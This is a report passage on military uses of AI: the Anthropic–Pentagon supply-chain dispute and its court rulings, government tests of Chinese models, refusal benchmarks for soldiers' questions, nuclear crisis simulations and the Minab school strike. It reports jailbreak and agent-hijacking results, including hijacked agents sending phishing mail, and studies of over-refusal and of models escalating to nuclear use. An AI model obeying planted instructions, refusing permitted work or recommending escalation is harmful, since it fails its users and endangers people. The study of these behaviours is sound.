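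The score was a poor measure of safety. The AI had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real pilot has. It won partly through head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because they risk collision. DARPA's follow-on program, in which APL worked with several companies, moved AI pilots into a modified F-16 called the X-62A, with safety pilots in the cockpit who could take over. DARPA reported in 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, and that the aircraft had flown a dogfight against a crewed F-16 in September 2023.

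Engineers can make commercial AI safer to use by testing a model in simulation, where a crash does no damage, then flying it under supervision and correcting it between flights. Much of this method came from the Air Force's long experience of flight testing, so only part of it counts as a norm from outside the military. The X-62A is a research aircraft, and passing such tests would not make an AI pilot ready for war.

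Two other university centers study questions relevant to human judgment over the use of force. Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) studies the human side of security problems. Howard University's institute studies tactical autonomy, including when people should trust autonomous machines. Such research could help a program decide how much information an operator needs, or how many drones one person can supervise.

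APL received about 59 percent of all federal commitments to UARCs in fiscal 2024, while the other 14 centers averaged roughly $64 million each. These figures cover all federal agencies and all kinds of research, so they do not measure spending on AI testing. But APL can keep specialists and test equipment between projects more easily than Howard can.

Long-term funding also lets a laboratory's staff compare several generations of a weapon and remember why an earlier test failed. They can hold clearances and examine classified systems that academic researchers never see. Since the laboratory doesn't sell the weapon, it loses less than the manufacturer if the weapon fails a test. That independence has become more valuable. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* warns that defense technology companies have gained a larger role in testing and overseeing products in which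 they have a financial stake.

A laboratory that gets most of its income from the Pentagon may hesitate to tell it that a favored program should stop. The same worry applies to China's Seven Sons of National Defense. Dependence is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that a laboratory has softened a result, and a sponsor that wants working weapons has reason to value bad news. Secrecy is a more certain problem, because if APL finds a dangerous fault in a classified system, other laboratories and the civilian developer may never hear of it. SEI's slides and CDAO's testing software don't have this problem because the Pentagon cleared them for public release.

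On balance, the centers seem well suited to passing on testing methods, especially for systems that the military owns and can inspect internally. They are less well placed to test the newest commercial models. A clearance can give a university researcher access to the network a model runs on, but the researcher still needs the company's permission to examine its weights or training data.

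## The court record of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Starting in 2024, Anthropic supplied its Claude models to US defense and intelligence agencies under terms that prohibited two uses. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions. When Anthropic refused, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to cut the company off from government work, and Anthropic sued in two courts. The lawsuits made public emails, memos and sworn statements of a kind that military suppliers and buyers normally keep private.

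### What Anthropic's limits did before the dispute

The fullest account is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. To protect the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and requires customers to accept a usage policy.

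Anthropic kept very little of its usual monitoring on the military version of its model. One safeguard gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts. The company also could not alter a model or shut it down once the military had it. To change anything, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested before approving it. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. These details come from a sworn declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector business, and the government offered no evidence against them.

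Anthropic had closed weights, a contract and a Top Secret clearance, but it knew roughly as little about what the military did with its model as DeepSeek knows about a copy on a PLA server. Its advantage over DeepSeek was that the Pentagon needed it for the next version of the model.

Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. The court record contains no example of the Pentagon changing a weapon or calling off an operation because of these prohibitions.

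Trained refusals interrupted some government work. The best-documented example in the case is from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. The refusals were unrelated to weapons, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

For two years the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic its clearance after 18 months of vetting, and CDAO signed the July 2025 agreement with the company when Hegseth was already secretary.

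### From negotiation to blacklist

In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. From December 4 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, which made "any lawful use" language standard, came in the middle of these talks. The dispute then moved quickly:

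- *February 24*: Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government.
- *February 26*: Amodei refused in a public statement.
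- *February 27*: At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Both allowed up to six months for the military to switch.
- *March 2*: Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk that Anthropic posed.
- *March 3*: Hegseth signed the formal determinations.
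- *March 4*: Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

Days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates the order to March 5 and the appeals court to March 6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the actions Anthropic had challenged in California.

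### What a supply-chain risk designation forbids

A supply-chain risk designation excludes a supplier from certain government purchases of information technology, on the grounds that someone could use its products to spy on or sabotage government systems. Hegseth relied on two statutes that give this danger similar names but define it differently. The table draws on Lin's order and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

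| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A provision Congress enacted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
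| What the Pentagon stops buying | The supplier's technology for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | The supplier's products, under the agency contracts that the order covers |
| What contractors must stop doing | Using the supplier's technology in their work on those systems | Using the supplier as a subcontractor on work for the agency |
| Notice to the supplier | Not part of the statute's own procedure | Required first, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
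| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review it |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25 |

Under either statute, a drone maker could not build Claude into a targeting system for the Air Force, but it could still use Claude to write advertisements for its civilian drones. Hegseth's February 27 post prohibited both uses, and the government later conceded that he had no statutory basis for such a broad ban.

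In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff (2026) called the designation under the 2010 statute unprecedented. When the Pentagon first issued instructions for using that law, it described the threat as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

### The California ruling

Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on nearly all its claims. Most importantly, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech.

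Lin reasoned that Anthropic had held the same contract position for two years and that the private negotiations had been respectful. The government's record does not mention a supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public. Hegseth then attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. The government therefore had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had stayed silent. It could not prove this, partly because its lawyers argued that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was true, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

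Lin also found that the government had violated due process by blacklisting Anthropic without first giving it notice and a chance to reply. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) noted that it did not receive one of the determinations dated March 3 until March 19.

Lin held that Congress was concerned with covert attacks when it wrote the statute, and that a supplier that openly refuses a contract term is not an adversary planning sabotage. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He asserted that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record shows that anyone considered one. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment of Anthropic while he was negotiating with the company.

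The government's reasons also changed during the case. Michael declared on March 17 that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Meanwhile, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its newer model, Mythos.

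Lin rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she did not require the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic. Her finding that the official reasons were a pretext is persuasive because it rests on the government's own documents. Her finding about speech is more open to challenge. Anthropic published its refusal and its criticism in the same statement on February 26, so it is hard to tell which provoked the government's reaction a day later.

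### The appeals court's ruling and the dissent

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the 2018 statute, upholding the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. In April the court had declined to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict and what it considered a fairly contained financial risk to one company.

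Katsas's main reason was the model's training. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had blocked government users' requests more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably doubt that Claude would perform as needed.

Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. In his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term that the department considered essential, not because it supported regulating AI. He considered prompt notice and a later chance to contest the decision enough for due process.

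The two courts disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently. "Any person" who might "manipulate" a product covers more conduct than an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system. The wording does not explain their disagreement over the First Amendment, where they inferred different motives from the same events.

They also described the overseas operation differently. According to Michael, an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in the operation. Lin noted that the record contains no explanation of the executive's concern and no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop the use. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object, and Michael's own memo described the use as clearly permitted. The incident is weak evidence that Anthropic would withhold its model in wartime.

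Under Katsas's reasoning in the appeals ruling, safety training that causes a model to decline a military request can help justify excluding its maker, just as contract terms can. Nearly every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so the government has wide discretion over whom to exclude. A lab that wants to stay eligible therefore has a reason to remove refusals before anyone asks it to.

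Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the dissent depended on the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Its summary says Henderson thought Anthropic met the definition, but it probably omits the word "not" by mistake, since that view would have supported the majority. Henderson's remarks at the May hearing support this reading. As quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the judge saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

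### The request for a rehearing

The two rulings gave Anthropic a victory that changed little at the Pentagon. On September 3, a week after Lin's decision, Michael announced that the company was still designated a supply chain risk for the department and its contractors, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 law was indeed still in force.

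On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full appeals court, to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad intent, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

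The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

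Congress could also settle part of the question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a pending defense bill would bar the government from designating an American company because it declined contract terms. If that became law, Lin's view that an open refusal differs from sabotage would no longer depend on how judges read "adversary".

### The case for each side

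The government's basic argument is that a company should not be able to prohibit a military operation that the law permits. Commanders answer to an elected president and to Congress, which writes the laws, while a company answers to its owners. A limit that seems harmless in peacetime may also be dangerous in a war that nobody predicted when the company wrote its policy.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a narrower version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that sides with the government. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Thayer objects when a supplier of something essential takes the business but keeps control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what they have.

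According to Michael's declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer facing incoming missiles might not have time to call. The arrangement would also have given a company employee a say in a military decision, which is a better reason to object than anything in the record about sabotage.

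One of the government's technical claims, that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of a battle, was wrong, and the government abandoned it. Its concern about hidden behavior in a future version is more serious. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of values, and a buyer can't read those values in the finished model or test it in every situation. But the same is true of other labs' models, so the concern is a reason to test all suppliers' models more strictly and doesn't explain why Hegseth designated only Anthropic.

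The first of Anthropic's two arguments is about reliability. Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He based these judgments on the company's training and testing, and told Michael that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations.

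The second argument is that a seller may decline to sell, which doesn't require Anthropic to prove that its limits are wise. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said at the appeals hearing that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it.

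The reliability argument is the stronger one for a military audience, because militaries don't want weapons that attack the wrong people. But it supports requiring a test more than it supports a permanent ban. If a later Claude passed a demanding test, the argument would no longer apply, and the Pentagon could reasonably ask why its own testers shouldn't judge the result. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would remain, since Amodei also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Its general position that giving up the limits would contradict the company's values would also remain.

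### Whether the Pentagon objected to the limits or to their enforcer

Most of the evidence suggests that the Pentagon objected mainly to a company having authority over military decisions. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors would never hold "any veto power". When he announced the designation, he accused Anthropic of wanting such a veto. Michael complained about an "approval role". Neither man argued that Claude was ready to choose targets by itself.

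Days after the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, OpenAI obtained language on surveillance that resembled one of Anthropic's limits. This supports the same conclusion, because it shows that the department could tolerate such a limit from another supplier.

The Pentagon's reason for rejecting the limit on autonomous weapons is less clear, because no supplier is known to have obtained one stricter than existing law and policy. The Pentagon may have objected to the limit's content, or it may consider any limit beyond the law a veto. Michael's memo also stated that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law".

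As with OpenAI's terms, the timing suggests that leaders' orders mattered more than the purchasing institution. Anthropic's restrictions survived Hegseth's arrival in office and lasted until he made removing them department-wide policy. Military usefulness explains the outcome less well, since Hegseth was prepared to lose a model he admired to remove two limits on uses that Anthropic thought the model was unfit for.

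### What other companies did

Anthropic's rivals accepted lawful-use terms, but the designation can't have caused all of those decisions. xAI agreed before Hegseth announced the designation, and OpenAI signed the day he announced it. Google and the remaining companies signed later, knowing what had happened to Anthropic. They may have feared the same treatment, although Hegseth told Amodei in February that other vendors had never raised concerns like Anthropic's, so they may simply have wanted the business.

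There is better evidence that the designation worried Anthropic's customers. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company with concerns about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These accounts come from Anthropic's own declarations. The government pointed to the company's growing revenue in spring 2026, but Lin gave that growth little weight because the injunction had already suspended the measures.

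The appeals ruling renewed the pressure on contractors. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider eliminating Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic while their employers were selling to the Pentagon.

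One case can't show how the Pentagon treats companies that refuse quietly. A supplier that declines a weapons project might lose only that project, leaving no lawsuit or public record. Anthropic was also unusual in having the most widely used model on classified networks, a chief executive who wrote about the issue, and enough other revenue to pay for a long legal fight. The case also doesn't show that the two limits prevented any harm, because nobody outside the military knows whether the military would have used Claude in the prohibited ways.

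### A Chinese company that wanted to refuse

No Chinese AI company is publicly known to have refused the PLA and fought over it in court. The comparison therefore has to rely on Chinese law, licenses and what happens to companies that criticize the state.

A Chinese company could probably refuse quietly by not bidding for the PLA's public tenders. It could also ban military use in its license, as DeepSeek once did. There is no public evidence that the government punished DeepSeek for this, but the ban does not seem to have deterred the PLA, so officials had little reason to care about it.

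A Chinese company would find it harder to refuse a direct request. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources after declaring a mobilization. The United States has compulsory powers too, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed, but Anthropic could have challenged such an order in court. Article 13 of China's Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from accepting lawsuits over acts of state in areas such as national defense.

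Open criticism would also be riskier in China. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticized the country's financial regulators. Days later the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. They cited regulatory reasons, and the dispute did not involve the military, but other founders probably noticed the timing. Trump and Hegseth also retaliated against a critic, in Lin's view, but Anthropic was able to obtain an injunction within three weeks.

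A Chinese company may have better legal options in Washington than at home. In August 2026 the same appeals court ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company". The court left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected the procedure.

Anthropic's main leverage was that it could withhold the next version of Claude. A Chinese lab that publishes each new model's weights gives up that leverage, even if it never agrees to work with the military.

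## Tests of models and reports from war

When a military runs a model on its own servers, little of the maker's safety work remains except the behavior it trained into the model. Researchers can test that behavior directly, at least in the public versions of commercial models. Finding out what armed forces do with a model inside a targeting system is much harder. Most of what the public knows about the US strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

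### US government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates American and foreign AI models. In September 2025 it published results for three models from DeepSeek, whose models PLA units have asked for by name. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares them on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

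When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agents that use tools such as email. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

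Any military would want its AI agents to resist hijacking, even if its commanders had no interest in the maker's views on acceptable use. If an intelligence unit used an agent to summarize captured documents, for example, the enemy could plant a document with instructions to leave a certain base out of the summary.

CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to study Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But outside researchers had already published a similar result in January 2025. A team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's R1 model, which blocked none of them (Fortune, 2025).

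The test design is a better reason for caution. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Outsiders normally reach closed models such as GPT-5 through the maker's servers, where the maker can add filters. CAISI may therefore have compared Chinese models without these filters to American models with them. That would exaggerate the difference in training, but it would be a fairly realistic test of what a PLA unit gets when it downloads DeepSeek.

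Later Chinese models did better on some tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released in June 2026. Testers gave it 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. It refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI's tailored attacks took longer to succeed against it than against other open-weight models, but they took longer still against American closed models.

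However, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on a component of the Chrome browser. These tasks were not framed as openly malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. The American models were tested with their public filters on.

GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend heavily on whether the user states a harmful purpose. A military cyber unit would have little reason to state one, since its requests would normally look like engineering tasks. The refusals that CAISI measured might therefore rarely hinder the "intelligent penetration" that a PLA unit wanted for its cyber range.

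Some Chinese models also censor political topics. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Such censorship fits the priorities of China's civilian rules but would restrain few weapons. It could make a military model less useful, for example if an intelligence officer wanted a frank estimate of public opinion in Taiwan and the model gave the government's position instead.

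### How often models refuse soldiers' questions

Commercial models also refuse many questions that soldiers have good reason to ask. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 questions without help from AI. Each question had to be realistic, common and likely to trigger a refusal. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and used software to sort the replies. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

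| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected, blank or lacked the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 7.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 28.5 | 64.6 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.3 | 73.5 | 4.3 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 69.7 | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 |

The veterans chose questions because models were likely to refuse them, so these rates don't show how often soldiers meet a refusal in ordinary work. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes language models for the military, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models refuse too much. They argue that closed military models should refuse nothing.

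Refusals could well be a practical nuisance for PLA units too. In May 2026 one unit asked for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models. Of the four versions in the table, only DeepSeek's answered most of the questions. However, the veterans wrote in English, and the PLA may choose newer versions.

A model can also keep refusing requests after a company has adapted it for soldiers. One of EdgeRunner's own military models, built on an open-weight OpenAI model, still refused 96.7 percent of the questions. No contract clause or rule required it to retain the refusals from OpenAI's training, and EdgeRunner regarded the result as a defect.

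In another test, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), models rarely refused outright. The test has 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the US rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. One is about when an attack may go ahead if it will probably kill 15 civilians. The listed average scores range from 81 to 95 percent. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.8 percent, almost the same as GPT-4o's 95.4.

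The two tests differ mainly in their questions. Johns and colleagues asked models to identify a rule from three possible answers and reviewed the questions by hand to keep out violent content. The veterans' questions were closer to requests for practical help. A high score on the ARMOR test doesn't show that a model would apply the rule correctly to a blurred photograph of a building.

In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), an Air Force officer, compared 13 models for decision support to weigh refusals against other qualities a military might want. Perry gave factual accuracy the highest weight (1.5), privacy the lowest (0.8), and avoiding needless caution 1.1. Models from OpenAI and Meta scored best.

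The ranking itself is of little use today because Perry relied on 2024 data about models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Perry also used the weights to guide judgment and did not calculate a total score for each model. Perry did not score transparency or accountability because the benchmark data contained nothing on them.

Perry's argument about caution has held up better. Models score higher on civilian safety tests when they refuse questions about explosives or malware, but a bomb-disposal team needs to know how a device works. A refusal from a public chatbot may protect people, because the chatbot can't reliably tell that team from a bomber, but on a military network, where the user has a clearance and a job to do, the same refusal may put the team in danger.

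A refusal can still be a safeguard on a military network. Suppose an officer asks for a plan to shell a hospital to punish a town. The request is unlawful whatever the officer's clearance. FitzGerald and colleagues set out to collect legitimate questions, so their benchmark gives a model no credit for refusing an order like this, and a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. A buyer who wanted only "minimal refusal rates", a phrase the Pentagon at least proposed to OpenAI, would also give no credit for such a refusal.

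Perry still prefers an overly cautious model to an overly permissive one, because a person can overrule the cautious one. That is sensible for planning, when there is time to ask someone else, but less convincing when missiles are already on their way. Even then, an officer knows when a model has refused but may not notice when it gives a confident wrong answer.

### Language models in simulated crises

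Researchers have also tested what models recommend when countries are close to war. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models escalated in simplified conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones have escalated too.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes randomly replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

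At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. A tester who had tried only the open-ended games would have thought it quite restrained. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the difference.

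The games probably encouraged aggression. They had winners and losers, and at least one scenario presented a player's opportunity as possibly its last. Payne also had no human players for comparison. The results are good evidence that a model's restraint in one situation doesn't guarantee restraint in another, but they don't reliably show how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a real government.

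A much larger test produced milder results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight American and Chinese models. In the crisis scenarios, models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers, and either threatening or using them in 8 to 23 percent, depending on the model.

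The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. That is well short of Payne's 95 percent, so the competition or the scenarios probably also pushed the models toward nuclear use.

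In the larger test, a model's country of origin did not explain how often it chose nuclear options. The Chinese models GLM, from Zhipu, and DeepSeek chose them most often, but Baidu's ERNIE, also Chinese, chose them least. The country a model was advising mattered more. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

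Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and in the crisis scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the prompts. A staff officer who consults such a model once cannot know whether it would give the same advice if asked again. The study had no human answers for comparison, used only English prompts, and offered fixed options that did not include sending a private message to the other side.

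In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), researchers found that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. They therefore used a game between two invented countries, in which a model had to choose a level of pressure in the final round. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often in this game when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

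The more realistic danger is that a language model will shape the options a commander sees, rather than decide on nuclear war itself. No one in these studies proposes giving a model that decision, and both China and the United States have said that humans will stay in control of it. Asking a model the same question many times, in different words and under different deadlines, would be an easy way to find unstable advice before a military relies on it.

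### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program made by the data company Palantir. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026), the program helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though an officer may have had longer to examine each one, since many people work at the same time and planners can prepare targets long before a war. But targets prepared early can go out of date. If an analyst identified a building as a barracks years ago, someone has to check that it is still a barracks before the missile is launched. Without enough people to do that for a thousand targets, a military has to rely heavily on its database being correct.

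Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). His statement is compatible with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed a given target. Perry argues that a chatbot inherently satisfies the directive's requirement for human judgment, because a person writes the prompt and interprets the answer. By that reasoning, an officer who approves a target list after a glance would meet the requirement.

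### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and the article relies on a Bloomberg investigation.

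Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Press accounts that Newsweek drew on also mention ignored warnings. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, since AI was only one of several causes the officials named.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The company and the officials could both be right. Maven may have accurately displayed what was in the database, and officers may have trusted a record that was out of date. Whether that counts as a software fault depends partly on what the screen showed. If it showed the target but not the age of the image, the design made the mistake easier to miss.

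Nobody has established what Claude did in the strike, if anything. Maven reportedly still ran Claude at the time, because Trump's order the day before had given the military up to six months to drop Anthropic's products. Amodei said he didn't know what role Claude had played, which is believable because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts.

Anthropic's limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance would probably not have prevented the strike either, because they don't cover a person approving a bad target with Claude's help.

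The Pentagon does not appear to have published the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike. It began the investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that lawmakers demanded the results on July 13. Days earlier, Mabourakh's opinion article *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026) had accused the administration of withholding a finished report. The findings were still unreleased on November 26, according to Newsweek.

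The public account of the causes therefore relies on officials whose evidence outsiders cannot check. Some of them may have reason to blame software or budget cuts for a decision their colleagues made. The broad outline is still plausible, because old images and too few analysts are common reasons for striking the wrong building.

The Pentagon had cut staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. After a 2022 plan to reduce civilian casualties, it set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and placed specialists with military commands. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that Hegseth's Pentagon planned to close the center. Erfan says the civilian-protection office was gutted before the war.

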